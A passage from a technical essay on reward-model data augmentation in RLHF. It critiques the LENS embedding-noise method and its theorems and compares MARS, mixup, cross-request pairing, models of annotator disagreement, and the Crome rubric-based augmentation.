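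LENS does not turn the noisy embeddings back into text. This saves compute, because no language model has to write or rank new answers, but it also prevents anyone from reading a synthetic answer to check whether it belongs on the preferred or rejected side of its pair.

### Adding noise to a compressed embedding

Tao and colleagues embed each request and its answer together as the final hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, which gives 4,096 numbers. They compress these to 16 with a variational autoencoder, add noise to the 16, and use the autoencoder to expand the result back to 4,096.

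An ordinary autoencoder turns each input into a single point, its code, and learns to rebuild the input from the code. Nothing in its training controls what lies around the codes, so a slightly shifted code may decode into something unlike any real input. A textbook chapter, the University of Maryland's *Variational Autoencoders (VAEs)*, describes the variational version as replacing these fixed mappings with probabilistic ones, so that the network can also generate new data. The encoder gives each input a small cloud of possible codes, and the decoder has to rebuild the input from a random point in the cloud. The loss for an embedding $e$ is

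$$\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid e)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\bigr),$$

taking squared distance as the reconstruction error. Here $\hat e$ is the rebuilt embedding and $q(z\mid e)$ is the cloud. The second term is a penalty for clouds that differ from a standard normal distribution. In one dimension, a cloud with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ costs $\tfrac12(\mu^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2)$. That is 0 for a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Moving the mean to 2 costs 2, and shrinking the standard deviation to 0.01 costs 4.1. The penalty therefore stops the clouds from shrinking to points or drifting far apart, which would leave gaps that the decoder never learned to handle.

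The full procedure is:

1. Embed the winner and the loser of every comparison.
2. Train the autoencoder on these embeddings, with an extra term that pushes each winner's cloud away from its loser's.
3. Add Gaussian noise to each code several times, and keep the noisy codes that are most probable under the learned distributions.
4. Decode them into synthetic embeddings.
5. Pair winners with losers, both original and synthetic, and record the winner as better.
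6. Train a small two-layer network on the old and new pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

The extra term uses the Wasserstein distance, which for these clouds combines the distance between their centres with the difference in their spreads. A weight $\gamma$, normally 0.1, scales the term.

### What the first theorem guarantees

Tao and colleagues prove that the noise can reduce a pair's margin only by a limited amount. Write $e^+$ and $e^-$ for the original winner and loser, and $\hat e^+$ and $\hat e^-$ for synthetic versions of the same two answers. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

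$$r^*(\hat e^+)-r^*(\hat e^-)\;\ge\;r^*(e^+)-r^*(e^-)-2L_r\bigl(L_g\,t_\delta+\varepsilon_{\text{rec}}\bigr)^{\alpha}.$$

- $t_\delta$ is how far the noise can move a code. It grows with the size of the noise and roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates.
- $L_g$ is the most by which the decoder can stretch a distance.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{rec}}$ is the largest error the autoencoder makes in rebuilding an embedding without noise.
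- $L_r$ and $\alpha$ limit how fast the reward $r^*$ can change.

The expression in brackets is therefore the maximum distance between a synthetic embedding and its original. The factor of 2 accounts for changes to both answers, as in the earlier Lipschitz bound.

The smoothness assumption, given in an appendix, is that the reward is Hölder continuous, meaning that two embeddings a distance $D$ apart differ in reward by at most $L_rD^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the Lipschitz condition, and smaller values allow steeper changes over short distances. For example, with $L_r=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, moving an embedding by 0.01 can change its reward by up to 0.1.

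Tao and colleagues do not estimate $L_r$ or $L_g$, so the size of the guarantee is unknown. Suppose both are 1 and $\alpha=1$. With 16 coordinates, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives $t_\delta=0.64$. They report an average squared reconstruction error of 0.83, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.91. The theorem uses the largest error, but even with this typical distance in its place, the margin can fall by $2\times(0.64+0.91)=3.1$. That is more than the average original margin of 2.86, so the theorem would not guarantee the order of an average pair.

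More than half of that loss comes from the autoencoder's own error, which remains even without noise. The noise may also be smaller than assumed here. The experiments section gives 0.01 as the variance, but the appendix also gives it as the standard deviation. If 0.01 is the standard deviation, $t_\delta$ would fall to 0.064. The example run in the code's documentation, deeplearning-wisc's *VAE Sample Augmentation and Reward Model Training Pipeline (Minimal Reproducible)*, uses 0.01 as the standard deviation.

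The losses in practice were much smaller than the worst-case bound. Tao and colleagues scored the pairs with a reference network trained on 100,000 comparisons. The average margin was 2.64 for the synthetic pairs and 2.86 for the originals, and 93.9% of the synthetic pairs kept their original order.

### Whose order the theorem preserves

The reward $r^*$ in the theorem is the best reward function that a small network of the chosen kind could learn from unlimited comparisons, not people's own reward. Tao and colleagues defend the smoothness assumption by pointing out that such networks are continuous when their weights are bounded, which is true regardless of what people prefer.

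Suppose two medical answers differ only in the word "not", and the language model gives them nearly the same embedding. People might strongly prefer one of them, but a smooth network has to score them almost equally. The theorem would still hold, because a little noise would barely change the network's scores. But that noise could easily move one answer's embedding past the other's. People would then object to the preference label, and the theorem doesn't account for that.

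The best network may also disagree with the person who made a comparison. The original margin in the theorem is then negative, and the guarantee starts from the order the person rejected. The 93.9% figure has the same limitation, because it only compares a network's ranking of the synthetic pairs with its ranking of the originals.

Some independent evidence suggests that nearby answers tend to have similar rewards. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that the more similar two answers' hidden states were in a language model's deep layers, the closer their reward-model scores were. This supports smoothness on average. However, the scores again came from a network, and a correlation can be strong even if a few small changes, such as adding "not", have a large effect.

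### Which pairs the theorem covers

Equation 8 of the paper pairs any preferred embedding in the dataset with any rejected one. Taken literally, it would pair a preferred answer about cooking with a rejected answer about tax. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons would produce a million pairs from the original embeddings alone, and people would have judged only 1,000 of them.

The theorem does not cover pairs that mix answers from different comparisons. Its proof bounds the distance between each synthetic embedding and its own original, then compares that bound with the margin of the original pair. This covers every combination within one comparison, such as the original winner against a noisy loser. But suppose the winner and loser have rewards of 1 and −1 for one request, and 5 and 3 for another. Pairing the first winner with the second loser gives a margin of −2, even with no noise. People only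 compared answers to the same request, so such a pair would also add a preference that nobody had expressed.

The experiments probably used far fewer pairs than Equation 8 allows, because the largest training sets were only eight times the original size. One noisy copy of each answer gives four pairs within a comparison, which would account for the fourfold sets. The twofold and eightfold sets would need further selection. The code's documentation describes a step that generates noisy pairs but doesn't specify whether both responses in a pair answer the same request, so it is unclear how much of the training data the theorem applies to.

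### A reversed inequality in the second theorem

Tao and colleagues also argue that synthetic pairs improve the reward model once there are enough original comparisons. Their reasoning is the trade-off between bias and variance from the salt example, with the bias coming from the imperfect autoencoder. For $N$ original comparisons and a training set $k$ times as large, the ratio of the two error bounds, with augmentation and without it, is roughly

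$$\frac{1}{\sqrt k}+\Bigl(1-\frac1k\Bigr)\rho\,N^{1/2-p}.$$

Here $\rho$ compares the sizes of the two kinds of error, and $p$ measures how quickly the autoencoder improves with more data. If $\rho N^{1/2-p}$ is below 1, augmentation lowers the bound for a large enough $k$.

They estimate $p$ at 0.26, and their other estimates make $\rho$ about 0.37. The condition is then $0.37\,N^{0.24}<1$. The left side grows with $N$, so the condition holds only when $N$ is below about 66. The last step of the proof reverses the inequality and concludes that augmentation helps when $N$ is above 66.

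With the correct direction, the theory predicts benefits only for tiny datasets. At 1,000 comparisons and eightfold augmentation, the ratio is about 2, so the bound is about twice as large with the synthetic data as without it. A larger bound need not mean a larger error, so the method can still work. In the experiments, augmentation helped at every size from 100 comparisons to 50,000, though the theorem does not explain why.

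### Results with a thousand comparisons

The main experiments start with 1,000 comparisons from either HH-RLHF, which contains human judgments of how helpful and harmless chatbot answers are, or TL;DR, which contains judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. To test a reward model, Tao and colleagues generated 16 answers to each new request with Llama and used the reward model to select one. Skywork, a much better trained reward model, then scored the selected answer. The table gives the average scores.

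| Reward model and synthetic data | HH-RLHF, none added | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold | TL;DR, none added | TL;DR, eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned, text | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Small network, text | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Small network, direct noise | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Small network, Gaussian samples | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
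| LENS | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for LENS, such as 2.17 instead of 2.20, but the differences are too small to change the comparison.

The second row is the fairest comparison, because LENS uses the same kind of small network. With eight times the data, synthetic text raised the network's score to 1.73 and LENS raised it to 2.20. A reward model trained on a full dataset of more than 100,000 comparisons ranked the synthetic texts, so those pairs carried information from far more than 1,000 judgments, an advantage LENS didn't have. Generating data took 0.2 hours with LENS and 3.6 hours with synthetic text.

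The gains also appeared with five other language models. For the largest, Qwen-2.5-14B, fourfold augmentation raised the score from 1.27 to 2.05. When Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on answers selected with the two kinds of reward model, GPT-4 rated the LENS version higher 61% of the time.

Skywork and GPT-4 are both models, so none of these results measures whether people agree with the picks. In one of the paper's examples, a Reddit user asks whether Portland's "2+1" rule on how many people may share a rented home is a law or only a guideline. The reward model without augmentation picked a summary that names the city and asks the question directly. LENS picked one that leaves out Portland and ends with the stray words "Stuff to do." Skywork scored the second higher, at −0.8 against −2.3. Many readers would probably choose the first, although it also trails off into a muddled extra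 question.

### What the failed controls show

Adding noise directly to the 4,096 numbers in the raw embedding barely changed the score. Nearly all of the noise probably fell in directions that don't affect the reward, so the noisy pairs had the right labels but added almost no useful training information. If the noise had reversed many labels, the score should have fallen as synthetic pairs were added, but at eightfold augmentation it was 1.46, slightly above where it started. The result therefore doesn't show that preferences are erratic in the raw embedding space. Tao and colleagues don't report how much noise they used in this control, so a different amount might have worked better.

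The Gaussian samples were harmful, and adding more of them increased the harm. This control assumes embeddings follow a normal distribution and draws new ones from it, so a synthetic winner is no longer close to any particular answer. A thousand answers are also far too few to estimate how 4,096 coordinates vary together. The result is good evidence against labelling a point as a winner just because it resembles winners in general.

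The autoencoder restricts noise to the 16 directions that best describe real answers, and its settings matter a lot. The scores below are for fourfold augmentation on HH-RLHF. The network scored 1.43 on that dataset without synthetic data.

| Setting | Too low | Best | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 1.63 (at 0.001) | 1.96 (at 0.01) | 1.51 (at 1.0) |
| Weight $\beta$ on the penalty | 1.48 (at 0.1) | 1.96 (at 1.0) | 1.23 (at 5.0) |

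Nearly all of the benefit disappears when the penalty is weak, as expected if there are gaps between the codes. A strong penalty leaves too little information about the answers in the codes.

The noise results show that smoothness around individual answers can't be the whole reason LENS works. Noise with a variance of 1.0 matches the variance of the standard normal distribution that the codes are meant to follow, so it should turn most answers into quite different ones. Yet the reward model still scored 1.51, a little better than with no synthetic data. At a variance of 0.001, where the copies are close to plain reconstructions, it gained 0.20.

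### Whether the separation comes from the answers

Part of the remaining explanation may be that the autoencoder uses the preference labels. Its encoder ends in two separate layers, one for preferred answers and one for rejected answers, so the same text would get different codes depending on its label.

The two layers alone can satisfy the separation term. Suppose the preferred layer adds 1 to the first coordinate of every code and the rejected layer subtracts 1. The two groups are then 2 apart along that coordinate, even if the answers themselves are indistinguishable. In a plot by Tao and colleagues, preferred and rejected codes form separate clusters, but the two layers could produce such clusters from random labels. One could check this by swapping the winner and loser in a random half of the comparisons and retraining the autoencoder. If the clusters remained, they would not be evidence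 that people's preferences have this shape.

Tao and colleagues did test how much of the network the two groups should share:

| Parts of the autoencoder shared by winners and losers | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.35 |
| Everything except the final encoder layers (LENS) | 1.96 |
| Everything | 1.47 |

When winners and losers shared every layer, the encoder had to treat all answers alike. Adding noise then relied much more on smoothness and raised the score by only 0.04. The separate layers account for the other 0.49, so most of the gain from LENS depends on giving the generator the preference labels. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

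Using the labels is legitimate, since people supplied them, but it changes what the method assumes. If the decoder uses the offset between winners and losers, each synthetic response will carry some of what its group has in common. The reward model then learns a general direction from worse to better, which is much closer to a linear reward than one would expect from the theorem. That direction would help with preferences that are the same for every request, such as politeness, but it would be misleading where people want short answers to some requests and long answers to others.

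The evidence that LENS exaggerates the difference between winners and losers is mixed. The reference network gave the synthetic pairs a slightly smaller average margin than the originals, which suggests that LENS does not exaggerate the difference at its normal settings. But raising $\gamma$ to 0.5 or 1.0 lowered the final scores, and Tao and colleagues suspect that the synthetic pairs had become too easy to tell apart. A real common direction may also exist, since *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than answers with different labels, and that this gap widened in deeper layers.

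### Augmenting the close comparisons

LENS treats all comparisons alike. Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, criticise both this kind of uniform augmentation and methods that work on representations without checking where the reward model is struggling. Their own method paraphrases answers, and it makes more paraphrases for comparisons in which the current reward model sees little difference between the two answers. Comparison $i$ receives a share of the total proportional to

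$$e^{-\tau\lvert m_i\rvert},$$

where $m_i$ is the model's margin and $\tau$ sets how strongly to favour close comparisons. With $\tau=1$, a comparison with a margin of 0.1 receives about 18 times as many paraphrases as one with a margin of 3. The method recalculates the shares in every round of training.

The paraphrases all answer the same request. Two paraphrases of the winner and one of the loser, together with the originals, make $3\times2=6$ pairs, five of them new. The paraphrases are ordinary text, so a person could check the label on each pair. The vicinal assumption is that rewording the answers doesn't change which answer people prefer, and this will fail if they chose the winner for its wording.

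The theoretical argument for close comparisons is that the loss has more curvature when the margin $m$ is small, and more curvature lets the data determine the model's parameters more precisely. The curvature is $\sigma(m)\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr)$, which is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.105 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. For a linear reward model, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that adding close comparisons increases the average curvature in every direction if the new pairs are varied enough. The proof assumes that every original comparison has a larger margin than every new one. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since the method works by finding original comparisons with small margins.

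The curvature formula does not contain the label, so curvature is equally high whether the label is correct or incorrect. This argument is in tension with the LENS theorem, under which labels are safest when margins are large. The two are compatible only if the model's margin differs from people's. If one answer contains a plain factual error that the reward model has missed, people are sure which answer is better but the model's margin is small, so extra paraphrases are safe and useful. If people are also split, the original label was nearly a coin toss, and the paraphrases add more copies of it.

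The rule also ignores the sign of the margin, so a comparison that the model confidently ranks against the person's label, with a margin of −4, receives hardly any paraphrases. That comparison may be the most useful one to study, or the person may have mislabeled it by accident.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the method by training two small chatbots with the resulting reward models, using a third language model as the judge. Against uniform augmentation, MARS won 51% to 58% of the time across six tests, averaging 53%. It won 55% on average against West-of-N, which takes the opposite approach and builds new pairs from the answers that a reward model ranks best and worst. These advantages are small, and a 51% win rate would need about 10,000 independent judgments to be two standard errors above 50%.

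The comparison did not include LENS or any other method that perturbs embeddings, so the criticism of such methods has not been tested directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that one could perturb representations and still use their rule to decide where to do so. A revised version of *MARS* (2026) adds a second criterion, the distance in meaning between the chosen and rejected answers, to sharpen the contrast between them. The separation term in LENS has a similar purpose.

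### Mixup in a text reward model's hidden states

Researchers could also apply mixup inside a text reward model by blending the hidden states of two comparisons. There seems to be little published work on this, although Manifold Mixup already provides a method.

Whether blending embeddings assumes anything about people depends on which layer is blended. The reward model's last step is linear, so blending the final hidden states of two pairs with margins $m_1$ and $m_2$ always gives a margin of exactly $\lambda m_1+(1-\lambda)m_2$. Blending at this layer changes only how strongly each comparison affects the model's training.

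Suppose two comparisons both have a label of 1, and the model gives the first a margin of 4 but wrongly gives the second a margin of −1. In ordinary training, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the second margin has size $\tfrac12\times0.73=0.37$. In a half-and-half blend, the combined margin is 1.5 and that gradient shrinks to $\tfrac12\times0.18=0.09$. Mixup at this layer therefore weakens the correction on a comparison the model gets wrong when it is blended with one the model gets right. This helps if the second label was a mistake, but if the label was correct, the model learns less from it.

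Blending at an earlier layer is different because the layers after it are nonlinear. Training on the blends would push the reward to change linearly between two answers in that layer's space, and whether people's preferences are linear there is again an open question. Blending answers to different requests would also produce a state that belongs to neither request. Blending token by token raises the same problem as averaging robot movements step by step, because the tenth word of one answer seldom corresponds to the tenth word of another. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022) describes AlignMixup, which aligns the features of two images before blending them, and text would need a similar step.

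## Whether augmentation creates preferences nobody expressed

The methods described so far train models on comparisons that no person made. Many of these comparisons are harmless because people would agree with them if asked. Others, called unexpressed preferences here, are ones that people might reject. They can get into the training data when the items are impossible to judge, when a method compares answers to different requests, or when it merges the views of people who disagree.

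### Items that nobody can judge

People cannot read the embeddings that LENS creates, so they cannot object to how it ranks them. Blended hidden states have the same problem. MergeMix avoids it by creating patchwork pictures, which people can look at to reject a false ranking.

People can't read the synthetic pairs, but they can still object to how those pairs affect the scoring of real answers. A reward model uses the same parameters to score both, so training on synthetic embeddings can change which of two real answers scores higher. A researcher could train one reward model with the synthetic pairs and one without, collect the pairs of real answers that the two models rank differently, and ask people which ranking is right. If people usually choose the ranking from the model trained without the synthetic pairs, augmentation has given the other model preferences that they reject. This test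 would not require turning any embedding back into text.

### Comparing answers to different requests

Developers normally ask people to compare answers to the same request, but Tao and colleagues' rule, taken literally, pairs every preferred answer with every rejected one. With 1,000 comparisons, 999,000 of the million pairs would contain answers to different requests.

The human comparisons contain no information about how the rewards for one request relate to the rewards for another. To see this, add a constant $c(x)$ that depends only on the request $x$ to the reward of every answer $y$:

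$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x),$$
$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The constant cancels, so every margin within a request and the Bradley–Terry loss stay the same. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the loss shows which answer should score higher but not whether either is good.

The constants don't cancel in a comparison across requests, because the margin includes $c(x_1)-c(x_2)$. Training on such pairs therefore fixes the constants. In the earlier example, the answers to one request have rewards of 1 and −1, and the answers to another have rewards of 5 and 3. Unrestricted pairing adds two comparisons. In one, the first request's winner should beat the second request's loser, but the margin is −2. In the other, the second request's winner should beat the first request's loser, and the margin is 6. If we change only the constants, the loss on these two pairs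 is smallest when their margins are equal. Lowering both rewards for the second request by 4 makes them equal and gives the answers to each request rewards of 1 and −1.

The same calculation works for any number of requests. Unrestricted pairing pushes the winner and loser of every request towards the same average reward, although nobody said that all requests received equally good answers. People would object to this if one request got two excellent answers and another got two dangerous ones.

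This matters when developers use the scores to pick the best answers from a large pool covering many requests, for instance to build a training set. It has no effect when a developer only compares answers to the same request, because the constant is the same for all of them. The main tests of LENS chose among 16 answers to each request, so they could not directly detect this problem.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied this kind of selection using 378 requests, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the 30% of answers that a reward model scored highest. With six different reward models, the selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each answer's score the average score of separately generated answers to the same request. This removed most of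 the score differences between requests without changing the ranking of answers within each request. When they selected answers using these adjusted scores, the average rating fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points with all six models.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski changed the scores after training and did not train on pairs from different requests, so their result is indirect evidence about unrestricted pairing. It does suggest that treating all requests as equally well answered reduces performance. Three of the six models had learned only from comparisons, which leave each request's constant free, yet they lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their constants must have contained useful information about which requests had better answers, even though the loss did not require it.

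People could supply the missing information. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match the average human rating of the answers to each request. With the larger of two models, the selected answers scored 0.12 points higher than without this training. When the researchers shuffled the averages among the requests, nearly all the benefit disappeared.

One could also ask people directly which of two answers to different requests served its own request better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that such comparisons should produce more accurate labels, because answers to different requests tend to differ more in quality. But a reward model supplied the labels in its experiments, so the results don't show how accurately people would make these comparisons. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts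 answers to different requests without asking anyone to compare them. It found that pairs were useful only when their requests were related, and it gives more weight to pairs whose requests are similar in meaning.

### When people disagree

Suppose one person strongly prefers answer A to answer B and another strongly prefers B. If a method merges their labels, the training data contain one comparison with a soft label of 0.5, which looks like indifference even though neither person is indifferent.

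However, ordinary training leads to the same result without blending. The loss is linear in the label, so the average loss on labels of 1 and 0 equals the loss on a single label of 0.5, and the best margin is 0 in both cases. The averaging comes from fitting a single reward to both people. If seven people in ten strongly prefer A and the other three strongly prefer B, the best margin is 0.85, the same as if everyone mildly preferred A.

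Blending adds something new when the two people judged different pairs. Suppose each extra metre per second of a robot's speed adds 1 to one person's reward and subtracts 1 from another's. The first person prefers a clip at 3 metres per second to one at 1. The second compares clips at 4 and 2 metres per second and prefers the slower one. With a weight of 0.7 on the first comparison, mixup creates a pair at 3.3 and 1.3 metres per second and gives it a label of 0.7.

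Nobody judged this pair. The first person would choose the faster clip 88 times in 100 and the second 12 times in 100, so the average probability is 0.5. The label is 0.7 only because the random draw gave more weight to the first person's comparison. If the draw had been 0.3, the label would have favoured the slower clip, even though neither person's tastes would have changed. Over many draws these errors tend to cancel, but the resulting average still describes neither person.

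### Reward models that allow for differences

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, replace the single reward with four. Each of four "experts", which are parts of one neural network, scores a robot trajectory. Another part of the network, called the router, looks at the trajectory and decides how much weight to give each expert. The final reward is the weighted average:

$$r(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\tau)\,r_k(\tau),$$

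where $g_k(\tau)$ is the weight on expert $k$ for trajectory $\tau$.

The table compares PrefMoE with the same network using only one expert. The scores measure how well robots performed the task after training on the learned reward.

| Tasks | People who gave labels | One expert | Four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 100 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 100 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
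| Robot-arm tasks | 10 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

(The published average for walking and running with four experts is 84.3, but the six scores behind it average 83.5.)

Extra experts also make the network larger, which could explain some of the gain. But when Yuan and colleagues varied the number of annotators on the walking and running tasks while keeping the number of comparisons fixed, the advantage was negligible with 10 annotators and large with 100. This suggests that the experts help the network handle disagreement among annotators.

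PrefMoE still can't represent disagreement between two people about the same pair of clips. The router's input includes the trajectory but not who judged it, so each clip gets one score. The experts can specialize in different kinds of movement, so one might reward stability where another rewards speed. But if half the annotators prefer the faster of two clips and half prefer the slower, the score difference that best fits their labels is still 0.

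Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, allow preferences to differ in strength. They adapt DPO, a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons. Ordinary DPO multiplies every margin by the same number $\beta$, which sets how sharply people distinguish between answers. MixDPO treats $\beta$ as varying across comparisons, learns its distribution, and averages the resulting probabilities:

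$$P(A\succ B)=\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\bigl[\sigma(\beta m)\bigr].$$

Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO on PRISM, a dataset built to capture the different values of about 1,500 people. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's answers with those of a model that had not learned from preferences. With one small language model, the win rate was 51.1% for ordinary DPO and 59.6% or 62.3% for MixDPO, depending on the shape of the distribution. With another, the gains were only about 3 points. On HH-RLHF, where they expected people's preferences to vary less, the distribution that did best on PRISM had a win rate of 58.2%, well below ordinary DPO's 69.3%.

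In both versions, $\beta$ is always positive, so the probability is above one half whenever the margin is positive, and everyone has the same favourite. Two people with opposite preferences again produce a best margin of 0. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in strength but not in direction.

The trust values of Hosseini and colleagues, described earlier, allow for opposite directions, because an annotator's value can be negative. But their method would treat someone whose tastes are the reverse of the majority's as an annotator who is always wrong, and count that person's answers, reversed, as evidence for what the majority likes. To respect both preferences, a reward model would need information about whose preferences it is predicting and would have to give different people different scores.

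### Whether people can overrule the assumption

A good defence of augmentation is that every reward model contains preferences nobody expressed, because comparisons cover only a few items and the model scores everything. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) makes the related point that when a reward function doesn't fully specify what the user wanted, the behaviours that get rewarded depend on the training data and on which patterns the model learns most easily. Augmentation at least puts the assumption about unexpressed preferences into the data, where researchers can examine and change it.

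Some assumption is unavoidable, but an explicit one is not necessarily better than an implicit one. For instance, the constants that reward models learned implicitly were more useful than setting every request to the same level. Assumptions also differ in how easily new evidence can correct them. If people start judging the items that a method labelled by rule, their answers should eventually outweigh the rule's labels.

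Whether they do depends on the weight of the synthetic data. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, but a rule always labels B as better. With $n$ human judgments and $s$ synthetic labels on the pair, all weighted equally, a flexible reward model would fit a probability of

$$\frac{0.8\,n}{n+s}$$

that people prefer A.

| Human judgments | Seven synthetic labels for each judgment | 700 synthetic labels in total |
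|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The order comes out right only if synthetic labels have less than 37.5% of the total weight. If the number of synthetic labels is fixed, people provide enough judgments to overrule the assumption after about 1,170. They never do if the method adds seven synthetic labels for every human one, as in an eightfold training set.

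Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, analyse this trade-off more generally. They train on a mixture of real data and surrogate data, which are cheaper and come from another source, and give the surrogate data a total weight of $\alpha$. For estimating an average, the squared bias is $\alpha^2$ times the squared gap between the two sources' averages, so the best weight falls as real data accumulate. With a gap of 0.5, a variance of 1 per observation and unlimited surrogate data, the best weight is 0.5 for four real observations and 0.04 for a hundred.

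At the best weight, the cheaper data reduced the expected error however large the gap was. Jain and colleagues found that they could choose a nearly optimal weight by testing on real data held back from training. Their formulas assume that the cheaper data are independent of the real data, but blends and noisy copies are not. These reduce the variance less than independent data would, so the best weight for them is probably lower.

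*Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) studies a similar problem in opinion surveys, where researchers add answers from a language model to a small set of human ones. Too many synthetic answers can produce a narrow confidence interval that misses the true share of people who would answer yes. For each weight given to the synthetic answers, the method estimates how many researchers can add before the intervals become unreliable.

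Giving the synthetic pairs less weight doesn't help with comparisons across requests. Human comparisons between answers to the same request, however many there are, don't affect the constant added to the rewards of all answers to that request. So if a reward model is flexible enough, the synthetic pairs determine these constants even when their weight is tiny. People could overrule the assumption only by rating answers or comparing answers to different requests.

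One can also measure the error and subtract it. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that adding a few human labels to many AI labels does not generally correct the AI's biases. Their alternative has three steps:

1. Have the AI label the pairs that people have already judged.
2. Calculate how much the training loss on those pairs changes when the AI's labels replace the human ones.
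3. Subtract this difference from the loss on the large set of AI labels, after adjusting for differences between the two sets of answers.

If the AI always labels the first answer as better when only 80% of people agree, the correction has the same effect as lowering those labels from 1 to 0.8. The same idea could work for an augmentation rule, but only if people can judge the kind of item the rule labels. LENS would have no human labels to use in the first step.

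### Preferences that people construct when asked

So far, we have assumed that there is a right answer at points nobody has judged, which is what people would say if asked. Psychologists have found that this answer can depend on how the question is asked. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two gambles, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first gamble but put a higher price on the second. Slovic later argued that people often construct preferences when asked, using whatever considerations seem relevant, instead of recalling ones they already have.

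Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to chatbot training data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They distinguish constructed preferences from what survey researchers call non-attitudes, the answers of people who have no opinion but feel they should give one. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference, but if the person has no preference at all, the variation carries no information about values. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment about harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

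The wording of the question also affects how people compare behaviours, though the effect was fairly small in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In one experiment, people's preferences moved towards a different model of human choice from the one the new wording was meant to favour.

People are especially likely to lack settled preferences about blended items. Few have a view on whether a robot that glides along with both legs hanging down is better than one that stumbles. If they have to form a preference on the spot, an interpolated label can't contradict one they already hold.

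This doesn't make every label acceptable. A researcher could put the same comparison to people in several reasonable wordings. If between 60% and 75% prefer the first item, depending on the wording, a label of 0.7 is as defensible as any other in that range, but 0.3 is wrong under every wording. People who construct a preference also look at the items and think about what matters, whereas mixup uses nothing about the blended items except the mixing ratio to set the label.

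### Synthetic comparisons that people can read

Some augmentation methods produce ordinary text, which people can check. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, describe one called Crome. It aims to make reward models respond to the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy, and ignore superficial features, such as length. Crome works as follows:

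1. A language model lists five qualities that matter for the answers, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites rejected answers to improve one quality at a time, and chosen answers to make one quality worse. The better version becomes the winner of each new pair.
3. To make neutral pairs, Crome takes two answers to the same question, places them under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither is relevant.
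4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and Crome keeps the ones where that model is unsure or disagrees with the label.

Crome started with about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 supplied the judgments. It generated roughly eleven times as many new pairs and kept fewer than a quarter of them, so the final training set was about 3.5 times as large as the original.

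The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of three reward models ranked correctly. RRM is an earlier augmentation method that, among other things, teaches a reward model to prefer an answer to the question asked over an answer to a different question. Both answers appear under the same question, so almost everyone would agree with the label.

| Test | No augmentation | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
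| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench, a standard test of reward models | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench with reworded or reformatted text | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |

Crome did not improve accuracy on pairs like those in the original data, but it improved accuracy considerably on other kinds. The largest gain on RewardBench was in safety, where accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.1%. One would expect this pattern if the synthetic pairs mainly affected items that the original comparisons did not settle.

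People can object to Crome's labels because they can read both answers. They might find an "improved" answer longer but no clearer. They might also reject some ties. If one of two irrelevant answers contains instructions for making a weapon, most people would prefer the other. The loss for a tie is the same as the loss for two people with opposite preferences, so the reward model can't distinguish "neither answer is relevant" from "people disagree about this".

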